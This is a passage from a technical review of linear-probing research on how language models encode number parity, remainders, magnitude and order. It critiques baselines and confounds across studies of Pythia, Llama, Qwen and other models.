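Gomezjurado Gonzalez found the same in Pythia-160M, a small open-weight transformer language model, by probing it at the last digit of base-8 numbers. With random weights, probe accuracy was 1.00 for n mod 2, n mod 4 and n mod 8. For n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8, which also depend on the second-to-last digit, accuracies were between 0.73 and 0.94, far above the 0.06 and 0.13 expected from guessing. During pretraining, accuracy on both was 1.00 from the 1,000th step on.

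A random network can also do worse than the raw input. One-hot digits are enough for a perfect score on n mod 16, but in random Pythia-160M the second-to-last digit had to pass through untrained attention, which made it harder to decode. A probe result should therefore beat both baselines.

The baselines depend on the tokenizer and the train-test split. The table gives the accuracy I expect for parity when the classes are balanced and no test number appears in training.

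| Input | One-hot tokens | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Written number, one token per digit, probe at the last digit | 100% | 100% |
| Written number, one token for the whole number | 50% | 50% |
| Sum of two numbers, one token per digit, probe at the end of the prompt | about 50% | unknown |

Qwen and Gemma use one token per digit, so a perfect parity score on a written number is no evidence of learning, because the probe only has to recognise ten tokens. Llama 3 uses one token for each number from 0 to 999. Before training, the vectors for 71 and 73 are random and have nothing in common, so a probe that works on new numbers must be using something the model learned. Longer numbers in Llama 3 are an intermediate case because they are split into several tokens. The last token of 1234567 is "7", and a probe that has memorised the parity of each possible last token can classify longer numbers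 it has never seen.

The parity of a sum is the exclusive-or of the operands' parities, so a logistic regression on one-hot digits should score about 50%. A random network could do better by mixing the digits, but the Collatz results do not show how much better. A linear classifier can compute both Collatz targets, n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8, from one-hot digits, so neither tests whether random mixing exposes an exclusive-or.

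Even with good baselines, a probe can succeed where the model fails. Before fine-tuning on the task, a pretrained Pythia-1.4B got no Collatz steps right, but a linear probe recovered n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8 from it perfectly. Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not fit probes to a random network of that size, but both targets depend only on the last two digits.

### Labels that match the prompt format

Some confounds come from the dataset. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt for the type of reasoning a question requires. The dataset had 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction (applying rules), one for induction (generalising from patterns) and one for abduction (finding the best explanation).

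Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose to 100% at layer 32 of 40, or 80% of the depth (permutation test, p < 0.0002). This looks like a property that the model computes gradually, and many studies would have reported it that way.

Each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the labels for reasoning type also identified the benchmark. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and style, and the abductive questions have two answer options instead of four. All the prompts end with the same words, so the last token's early hidden states carry little information about the question. The rise in probe performance with depth may only reflect attention bringing these surface features into the last token.

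To test this, the team used regression to remove the source benchmark, number of answer options and response length from the layer 32 states. Probe accuracy fell to 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

This test is weaker than it looks because the source is also the label. Removing the source gives all three classes the same average, and we saw earlier that a logistic regression then does no better than a constant. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if Qwen3-14B used three distinct ways of reasoning. The team acknowledges that the method may remove real signal and leaves the test without the source feature to future work.

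Another of their checks looks wrong. They report 33.3% accuracy for a probe that sees only the number of options, but a probe that answered "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would be right on two-thirds of the questions.

The experiment shows that this dataset cannot distinguish a probe that detects reasoning type from one that detects format. This problem matters most for operator type. If all the multiplication problems come from one textbook and all the subtractions from another, a probe can reach 100% by recognising the textbook. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this. It is better to write all four operations in the same templates, or to train the probe on one format and test it on another.

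### Which training text makes parity readable

Researchers who train a model from scratch can change the data or the architecture and keep everything else fixed. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They then probed the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 for their remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and other values.

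They held out a tenth of the numbers at a time and averaged over ten folds and three seeds. Each number has only one embedding, so the probe could not succeed by memorising. They report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100.

| Model | Kappa, mod 2 | Kappa, mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
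| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

A kappa of 96 for parity corresponds to 98% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads instead of attending to all earlier tokens. The LSTM failed despite its strong wave at period 10.

Outside the embedding table, the LSTM also had about half as many parameters as the transformer. Capacity does not seem to be the main problem, since reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, largely fixed the problem for parity but only partly for mod 10. The within-class variation became more even, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest variance fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

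Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and changed what it could learn from the text.

| Change to the training | Kappa, mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Each number can interact with at most seven others | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Each number can interact with at most one other | 53.0 |
| Numbers cannot interact with each other | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
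| Numbers replaced by sequences of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The waves at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, even the last one, which keeps only how often each number occurs. But separability requires training the model on numbers in their usual surroundings, and it improves when numbers appear alongside other numbers. Parity was more robust than the last digit. When numbers could not interact, the kappa for parity was still 85.9, an accuracy of 93%.

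The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, also affected kappa. For mod 10, the transformer's kappa was 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another linear recurrent network, did better with AdamW, at 80.1 against 76.7 with Muon. A gap of this size between two pretrained models may therefore be unrelated to how well either does arithmetic.

The results for the unmodified transformer also confirm the theoretical point that a linear probe can be better at telling classes apart than at merging them. The ten-way probe for mod 10 had a kappa of 85.4, or about 87% accuracy. Because the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, this probe also gets that remainder right at least 87% of the time. But a linear probe fitted directly to mod 5, which has to group 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, had a kappa of only 63.5, or 71% accuracy.

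### Training on addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into several tokens, probes on the embeddings were nearly perfect for mod 2, 5 and 10 under both optimisers. When the numbers and their sums were all at most 999, probes for every remainder stayed near chance.

Their explanation is that a long sum forces the model to solve remainder problems. When each token holds three digits, every token of the answer is

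c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching tokens of the two numbers. Because the model used the same vectors to read and write tokens, this puts pressure on the embeddings to represent remainders. When every number and sum is a single token, the total never wraps around, and the model can solve the task in other ways.

One of the AdamW runs on short sums learned to add pairs it had not seen, yet parity could not be read from its embeddings. So a failed parity probe on embeddings does not show that a model cannot add. The tokenizer appears to be why parity was unreadable. In models trained on six-digit addition, parity became readable with three-digit tokens but not with a tokenizer that kept most numbers as single tokens.

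Probe accuracy for parity also depended on the base in which the numbers were written. Probes were perfect for mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 and for mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but they stayed at chance in base 16.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Knowing a number's remainder after division by 10 is equivalent to knowing its remainders after division by 2 and 5, and the same holds for 15 with 3 and 5. The number 16 cannot be split into smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, so the model has no smaller problems to solve separately.

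This explanation fits all three bases, but I find it incomplete. By the argument about long sums, adding in base 16 should also push the embeddings towards remainders for 2, 4 and 8, which divide 16. Testing more bases, such as 8, 9 and 12, would help to settle this. Still, the experiments show that learning arithmetic does not automatically make parity readable. In language models, parity is readable partly because people write numbers in base 10.

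### One task, two algorithms

None of these training experiments track depth, but Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did so with permutations in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained transformers on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to predict the order of the objects after each step. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, which has twelve layers.

Parity here means the parity of a permutation. With three objects, swapping two is odd, and moving all three one place round is even because it takes two swaps. A sequence of these steps is even if it contains an even number of odd steps, and odd otherwise. A model can therefore find the sequence's parity by counting odd steps, without working out where any object is.

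Each model learned one of two algorithms. In the *associative algorithm*, each layer combines neighbouring blocks of steps, so the hidden state at a token covers the last two steps after one layer, four after two layers, and 128 after seven, which is more than the whole sequence. In the *parity-associative algorithm*, the early layers compute the parity, which halves the number of possible orders, and later layers combine blocks to find which of the remaining orders is correct.

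Li and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer for the order of the objects and for its parity. Accuracy on the order rose in a similar way in both types of model, roughly doubling with each layer. Parity behaved differently:

| Algorithm | Where a linear probe can read parity |
|---|---|
| Parity-associative | From the early layers on |
| Associative | At no layer in some models, only at the last layer in others |

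Three objects have six possible orders, three even and three odd. At around the second layer of parity-associative models, the probe for the order gave the correct answer a probability of one-third, as we would expect if the hidden state held only the parity. Some attention heads in the early layers of these models attended mostly to odd steps. The team found no such heads in the associative models.

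In some associative models, parity never becomes linearly readable, even though the last layers encode the order, which determines parity. Like the circle of digits, the six orders can be arranged so that a probe can identify each one but no single weighted sum separates the even orders from the odd ones.

The same task can therefore give a parity curve that rises early, rises only at the end or stays flat. Which one appears can depend on little more than chance, since some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different algorithms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, while Pythia models usually learned the associative one if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect.

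The team could also influence which algorithm a model learned by changing what it was trained on first. Models that first learned to predict parity alone then learned the parity-associative algorithm. Models that first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm. A control group trained on random documents showed no change.

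The algorithms also generalised differently. Associative models tended to stay accurate on longer sequences, while parity-associative models kept getting the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right. An early parity signal was thus a sign of the less robust method, so early onset is not necessarily a sign of competence. Li and colleagues caution that their results are consistent with these two algorithms but do not prove that the models implement them exactly.

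### Depth curves across tasks and architectures

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer models from scratch on three tasks and fitted a probe to each layer. The tasks were to compute the running parity of a string of zeros and ones, the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of three objects, and the depth of nested brackets. The models included a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks.

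For parity and permutations, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer in every architecture. It rose over several layers in the transformer but stayed low until near the end in the others. For bracket depth, accuracy was already near 100% at the transformer's first layer and rose gradually in the other models.

The transformer's results fit the theory. Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which is a weighted sum of two counts, and one layer of attention can collect these counts. The transformer's attention heads did spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier brackets. Running parity also requires a non-linear step after the count. However, this cannot explain why bracket depth is harder at first for Mamba and the recurrent networks, and Jiang leaves open which property of the tasks produces the pattern.

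Jiang found similar differences after fine-tuning two pretrained models. Running parity became more readable with every layer in the twelve-layer Pythia-160M, but appeared late in the 24-layer Mamba-130M. Bracket depth was readable within Pythia's first few layers and became readable gradually in Mamba. So whether parity appears late may depend on the architecture, the task or, as Li and colleagues found, the particular training run.

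Jiang also warns that a common software option for saving Pythia's hidden states returns the state before each layer and then, as the final entry, the state after an extra normalisation step. Only the last point on a depth curve includes this step, so a rise or fall there may come from the normalisation.

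## Parity in pretrained language models

A linear probe can usually read the parity of a written number from a pretrained model's input embeddings. Few studies have probed directly for the parity of a sum, and their results are mixed.

### Written numbers

Fu and colleagues repeated their embedding probes on eight released models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Two of them, Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, are recurrent models, not transformers. For each model, the team used the numbers from 0 to 999 that the tokenizer keeps as single tokens, which gave 819 to 1,000 numbers depending on the model, and scored the probes on numbers held out of training. The table shows Cohen's kappa for the remainder after division by each divisor.

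| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 4 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | −10.4 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
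| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

The lowest kappa for parity, 99.4 in GPT-2, corresponds to an accuracy of 99.7%. The models must have learned to encode parity, since a probe on untrained embeddings could do no better than chance.

Mod 7 accuracy is at or below chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3. GPT-2 XL's kappa of −12.8 means an accuracy of about 3%, compared with 14% for guessing. This is probably because the probe relies on numbers with similar embeddings, which tend to share digits. Changing one digit by one changes a number by 1, 10 or 100, none of which is a multiple of 7, so the numbers most similar to 71, such as 70, 72, 61 and 171, all have a different remainder from 71. Similar numbers are a good guide to parity because a change of 10 or 100 leaves the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 unchanged.

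Mod 4 is harder than parity because it depends on the last two digits. 12 and 24 are divisible by 4, but 14 and 22 are not, so the answer depends on an exclusive-or of a property of the last digit and the parity of the tens digit. If an embedding were only a sum of one vector per digit, a linear probe could classify at most 80% of the numbers from 0 to 999 correctly, a kappa of 73. Four of the eight models score above 95, so their embeddings must also encode combinations of digits.

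Divisibility by 3 and 7 depends on all the digits. Larger models tend to do better on mod 3, but size is not the only factor. Mamba-2.8B has a kappa of 99.4, while the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B reaches 73.7.

Fu and colleagues then tested longer numbers, up to 999,999, which the tokenizers split into two or three tokens. They probed the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer in seven of the models, leaving out DeepSeek-V3. Kappa for parity was between 99.3 and 100, and for mod 7 it was between −1.8 and 2.7.

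The parity result for long numbers is weaker evidence than the result for embeddings, because a probe can memorise the parity of each possible last token, and the team reports no untrained baseline for these models. The mod 1000 scores, between 88.4 and 99.0, are more informative because when the last token has only one or two digits, the probe needs digits from an earlier token, which attention or recurrence must have carried forward.

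These experiments cover two depths, the embedding and one middle layer, and probe accuracy for parity is near its maximum at both. For a written number, accuracy often does not rise with depth.

### Why parity is readable so early

In base 10, the last digit determines parity, so a probe can read parity from a model that stores the last digit in a suitable form. Researchers had evidence of this before they probed large language models. *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers* (2021) fitted logistic regressions to vectors for whole numbers to predict whether a number is prime or divisible by 2, 3 or 4. The probes were trained on the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and tested on those from 1,001 to 2,000. They beat the baseline on every property, both with vectors from a recurrent network trained on integer sequences and with vectors from FastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments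 of its spelling. The digits in those fragments help, since the last two digits determine divisibility by 4.

Gould and colleagues (2023) found that, among the remainders encoded in language models' early hidden states, remainders modulo 10 were especially important. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, extended this from the last digit to every digit. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number up to 2,000 as a prompt and probed the hidden state at its last token, using a separate circular probe for each digit position. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a prediction as correct only if every digit was right.

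| Base used for the digits | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 2000 (the whole number at once) | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The averages cover layer 3 and later. The same kind of probe on the same hidden states averaged 16% or less in every base except 5 and 10. This control shows that the probes cannot extract arbitrary encodings. The study did not include an untrained network for comparison. This matters more for Mistral, which reads one digit per token, because a probe for the last digit only has to identify the token.

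The probes could have read parity perfectly and still scored only 16% in base 2. A number's parity is its last binary digit, but numbers up to 2,000 have as many as 11 binary digits, and the probes had to get all of them right.

Levy and Geva also plotted accuracy by layer and found it especially low before layer 3. They attribute this to the model needing its early layers to combine the tokens of a longer number. That explanation applies to the earlier digits, which attention has to bring to the last token, but not to the last digit, which determines parity and is there from the start. Accuracy for the whole number can therefore rise over the first few layers while accuracy for parity stays flat.

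Number words may behave differently from digits. When Levy and Geva applied probes trained on digits to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% at layer 14. A word such as "seventeen" contains no digits, so the network may need several layers to convert it into the format it uses for digits. Future work could test whether parity accuracy for number words rises with depth, since this experiment scored predictions of the whole number, not its parity.

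The circular arrangement also cannot fully explain why linear probes read parity, because a logistic regression for parity does no better than guessing on an evenly spaced circle of digits. Fu and colleagues' perfect score on Llama-3-8B shows that the model's embeddings also contain a component that alternates between even and odd numbers.

### The parity of a sum

A linear probe for the parity of a + b cannot exceed 75% accuracy if the hidden state is just the sum of the two numbers' contributions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports figures that can be compared with this limit. The paper studies why models that add well fail on numbers longer than those in their training data, and uses probes to test whether missing information is the cause.

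The team generated 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and gave the model prompts of the form "a+b=". They fitted ridge regressions to the hidden state at the position where the answer begins, training on three-quarters of the pairs and testing on the remaining 3,000. Each regression predicted a point on a circle representing the remainder, and the nearest valid point gave the class. For parity, the circle has only two valid points, so the probe amounts to a regression on +1 and −1.

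They compared two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, both fine-tuned on addition. One received only ordinary text. The other also received a vector for each number, built partly from waves with periods of 10, 100 and so on, and was trained with extra objectives that encouraged its hidden states to represent digits and carries. The table gives the held-out accuracy.

| Remainder | Guessing | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra number training |
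|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 10 | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| b mod 10 | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| (a + b) mod 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| (a + b) mod 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| (a + b) mod 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| (a + b) mod 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

In the ordinary model, the last digits of both written numbers are readable at the answer position, but the last digit of their sum is almost absent. The sum's parity score of 62.5% is below the 75% limit but about 14 standard errors above the 50% we would expect from a fitted probe on a plain sum, so the network has probably mixed the two numbers a little. An untrained network might also produce a signal of this size through random mixing, and guessing is the only baseline that Barman and colleagues report.

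This low score does not show that the model fails to compute the last digit. The ordinary model gave the exact answer to 94% of additions with numbers as long as those in its training data. About half the pairs in the probe experiment have a sum of 1,000 or more, which Llama's tokenizer splits into two tokens, with the last digit in the second. At the equals sign the model only has to produce the first token, so it can compute the last digit later. The study also does not report which layer was probed, and a probe at an early layer could miss a result that appears in a later one.

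With the extra number training, the probe reads the sum's parity perfectly, well above 75%, so the network must have combined the two numbers' parities by that point. But the training objectives pushed the model towards representing numerical structure, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary pretraining produces. Although the sum's parity was readable, the model did not learn a general method for addition. Its accuracy was 0.1% on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training.

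Yan's probe for the exact sum in Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives a better indication of timing. Its accuracy rose sharply around layer 16. The probe chose among ten candidates with different last digits, so a correct answer also gives the parity. A probe fitted directly to parity might do worse at the same layers, for the same reason that parity is hard to read from digits arranged in a circle. Fitting both probes to the same hidden states would show whether it does.

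### Five layers, three models

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B for 108 concepts, including parity. The prompts were additions and multiplications of numbers from 0 to 99. They read the hidden state at the equals sign after five layers of each model, the earliest being layer 4, and kept only the problems that the model answered correctly.

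Their test for decodability is looser than held-out accuracy. A concept passes if the average hidden states for its different values are further apart than in 99% of 1,000 random relabellings. With thousands of problems, a concept can pass even if the difference is small. All but 20 of the 1,465 combinations of model, layer, operation and concept with enough data passed.

For addition, three of the concepts are the same yes/no label or its opposite: the parity of the answer, whether the two numbers have the same parity, and the exclusive-or of their parities. Together they account for 45 combinations, so even if all 20 failures were among them, the parity of the sum passed in at least 25.

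If the set of problems is balanced, this suggests that the models combine the two parities, because a hidden state that is a plain sum should then have equal averages for odd and even sums. But removing wrong answers can upset the balance, and GPT-J got only 84% of the additions right and Pythia 77%. Llama got 99.6% right, so its problems stayed almost perfectly balanced, but it accounts for only 15 of the 45 combinations, and all 15 could be among the failures. The published totals are therefore not enough to determine whether Llama's hidden states hold the parity of the sum.

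Between 78% and 91% of concept pairs also overlapped more than random subspaces of the same size would, so a probe for one concept may succeed by detecting another. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by removing related concepts and repeating part of the analysis, but only for 46 concepts, not including parity. They probed five layers but reported the parity results only within totals, which do not show how those results vary with depth.

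### Divisibility in multiplication problems

In the 2025 workshop paper *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues asked whether language models represent operations such as addition and multiplication the way mathematicians understand them. They tested for the divisibility of the two numbers in "a × b", the geometry of the set the numbers come from, and algebraic properties of the operation.

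The models held a lot of information about divisibility, and some hidden states reproduced a familiar structure, such as a patch of the two-dimensional plane. But these representations tended to be local and not robust, so a pattern that holds for one range of numbers may not extend to others. The team calls its results mixed and did not find a consistent mathematical picture behind the individual successes.

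The team fitted probes at different layers of Gemma-7B to predict, from the hidden state at the equals sign, whether a is divisible by a chosen number. This gives scores across depth, but a is written in the prompt, so a probe can read its divisibility before the model starts to multiply. In the team's plots for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a and b range from 0 to 100. With only 101 values of a, a probe could memorise which are divisible unless it is tested on values it was not trained on.

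### How the surrounding sentence changes the picture

The experiments so far use bare numbers or calculations. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed the numbers from 1 to 9 in different kinds of sentence and compared the hidden states at the number. Some sentences described a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), and others dealt with comparison, arithmetic, counting order, primality or parity ("The set of odd numbers includes three"). They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

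In most contexts, the numbers kept the same arrangement relative to each other. The closer two numbers were, the more similar their hidden states, as on a number line. When Hu and colleagues rotated and rescaled one context's arrangement to fit another's, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled which number was which. They left the parity and primality sentences out of their number-line analysis because these contexts produced a different structure.

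The mathematical Qwen model also represented the numbers along different directions of the hidden state in different contexts. The main directions of one context usually captured less than a fifth of the variation in another. Linear maps still aligned most pairs of contexts, with correlations typically between 0.80 and 0.90, but the alignment was weaker for parity and primality. A parity probe trained on one kind of sentence may therefore fail on another, even for the same nine numbers.

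The team also measured the angle between a magnitude direction and a parity direction in the same model. They fitted the magnitude direction by regression and calculated the parity direction as the difference between the model's average representations of odd and even numbers. The angle was 88.8°, compared with 68.8° between magnitude and primality. They take this as a sign that the model stores parity separately from magnitude, while primality is partly tied to magnitude.

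The choice of numbers may explain much of this. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, so parity has no correlation with magnitude in this set. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so primality is correlated with magnitude. Even a model that stored only magnitude would therefore show a link with primality but not with parity. Unrelated directions are also nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

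A more serious problem is that the sentence can reveal the label. If a sentence says "odd numbers" before the number appears, attention can carry the word "odd" to the number's hidden state, so a direction that separates odd from even numbers may only separate the words "odd" and "even". Hu and colleagues did not test the parity direction on held-out numbers or sentences, and the shuffled baseline applies only to the comparison of arrangements. Testing a direction from the parity sentences on the quantity sentences, which do not mention parity, would show whether it represents the number's parity or only the word.

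Most of these results come from a single layer, at 75% of each model's depth. The team reports that the numbers were arranged consistently in middle and late layers, but does not give a layer-by-layer curve for parity.

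## Order and sign in pretrained language models

Unlike parity, which depends only on a number's last digit, the order of two numbers depends mainly on their lengths and first digits. A probe for order therefore relies on how the model represents magnitude, which several studies have measured layer by layer. There is much less evidence about the sign of a subtraction, although the order of the two numbers determines it.

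### Probing for a number's value

Zhu and colleagues fitted ridge regressions at every layer of LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Their prompts asked for the sum of two numbers of the same length, with 1,000 problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits. The probes predicted a number's base-2 logarithm from the hidden state at the number's last digit.

The fit was close at every layer, though slightly worse in the late ones. But R², the share of the variation that a regression explains, is a lenient measure here because length accounts for nearly all the variation in the logarithm of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. A probe that detected only the length would have an R² of about 0.99. The first layer of LLaMA-2-7B may encode little more than length, since the predictions there fell into horizontal bands, one for each length. The predictions were close to the true values at layer 10 and noisy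 again at layer 30.

A stricter measure is the share of predictions within 1% of the true value. A probe using only the length would score about 1%. The real probes did best in the middle layers but stayed below 50% at every layer. MLP probes were not clearly better, so the limit does not seem to come from the linear probes' use of a weighted sum.

The team also ran a control in which the probe had to predict a random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the prompt. This probe can learn only the length, and its error was consistently larger than that of the real probes. The hidden states therefore encode more than length, but these probes could not recover the exact value. Results for subtraction were similar, but the first number was always the larger one, so no answer was negative.

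### A compressed number line

Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted logarithms, so they showed that a weighted sum of activations recovers log₂ x. The word "linearly" in their title could suggest an evenly spaced number line, but the result is compatible with evidence for logarithmic spacing. Later papers have sometimes treated the two as conflicting.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing of number representations directly. They gave six models prompts such as "12=12, 995=995, 8=8, 104=", with numbers close to powers of ten, and took the hidden state at the final equals sign. They reduced these states to one dimension with principal component analysis (PCA) and with partial least squares (PLS). PCA finds the direction along which the states vary most, without using the numbers' values. PLS is supervised, like a probe, and finds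 a direction along which the states vary with those values.

They described the spacing with a fitted factor β, the ratio of each gap between neighbouring powers of ten to the gap before it. On a linear scale β = 10, because the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are equal, so β = 1. The table gives β for each method at the layer with the best fit.

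| Model | PCA: β | PCA: layer | PLS: β | PLS: layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 18 | 1.15 | 17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 8 | 4.65 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 3 | 2.62 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 3 | 14.87 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 1 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 4 | 1.93 | 6 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals the compression, because PLS stretches the line to match its target. But five of the six PLS values are well below 10 on their own scale, so PLS also reveals compression, though less than PCA does. The exception is Mistral-7B, whose value has a standard deviation of 8.28. The PCA value for Llama-3.1-8B means little, because the numbers were poorly ordered along that direction (a rank correlation of 0.41, against at least 0.93 in the other models).

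Length is a confound here too. In a control with random letter strings grouped by length, PCA also put the strings in order in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in both. The main direction explained less of the variation for letters than for numbers in every model, so length probably doesn't fully account for the ordering of numbers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distance between the hidden states of every pair in a set of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which doesn't require choosing a direction. In the upper 16 of 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference between two numbers' logarithms always predicted this distance better than the plain difference. At the best layers of Llama, differences in logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, and plain differences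 explained 14% to 32%.

Cacioli also fitted a linear probe for the logarithm, and its R² was 1.0 at every layer. A perfect fit is unavoidable with 26 values and 4,096 entries, which is why a probe's fit is such weak evidence about spacing. He argues that the earlier disagreement arose because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so linear probes succeed on it.

Levy and Geva argue that models represent a number as separate digits rather than a single value, partly because wrong answers often differ from the right one in individual digits instead of clustering around its value. A successful value probe cannot settle this, because the value of a three-digit number is 100 times the first digit plus 10 times the second plus the third, and a probe could compute that sum from separate digits. Cacioli found that the number of digits explained 8% to 15% of the variation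 in distances, while log-magnitude explained 55% to 63%, but this tests whether models encode a number's length, not whether they encode its digits separately.

An order probe can work with either format, but compression makes some comparisons harder. On a logarithmic scale, 8 and 9 are 0.17 doublings apart, while 998 and 999 are 0.0014 apart.

### Comparing numbers in different notations

Yuchi and colleagues studied pairs in which only one number is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They chose these because, they report, language models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy but make many mistakes when the notations differ. The dataset has 1,400 pairs for each length from 2 to 9 digits, and 1,600 of the 11,200 pairs form the test set.

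The order probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question. Separately, the team gave each of seven open-weight models one worked example and then the question, and checked the answer. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last two columns come from a fine-tuning experiment described below.

| Model | Order probe | Model's answer | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
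|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

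Guessing would give 50%, so the probes are far more accurate than the answers. GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% correctly.

The probes may not need a precise comparison to do this well. If both numbers have the same number of digits, as the description of the dataset suggests, comparing the first digits and guessing on ties gives 94.4% accuracy. Comparing the first two digits gives 99.4%. All the probes fall between these values except OLMo-2's, which is slightly below 94.4%. The paper reports no input-only or random-network baseline, so it is unclear how much of the probes' accuracy comes from training. The models' answers, however, were much less accurate than even the one-digit rule.

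### Magnitude first, order later

Yuchi and colleagues found that log-magnitude becomes readable only after several layers, and order later still. They report that order probes consistently exceed 95% in the higher layers. This must be a rough summary, because two of the seven models in their table fall slightly below 95%.

The team probed each number's magnitude at that number's last token but probed order at the end of the question. The delay may therefore reflect the timing of attention and does not show that the models compute order late.

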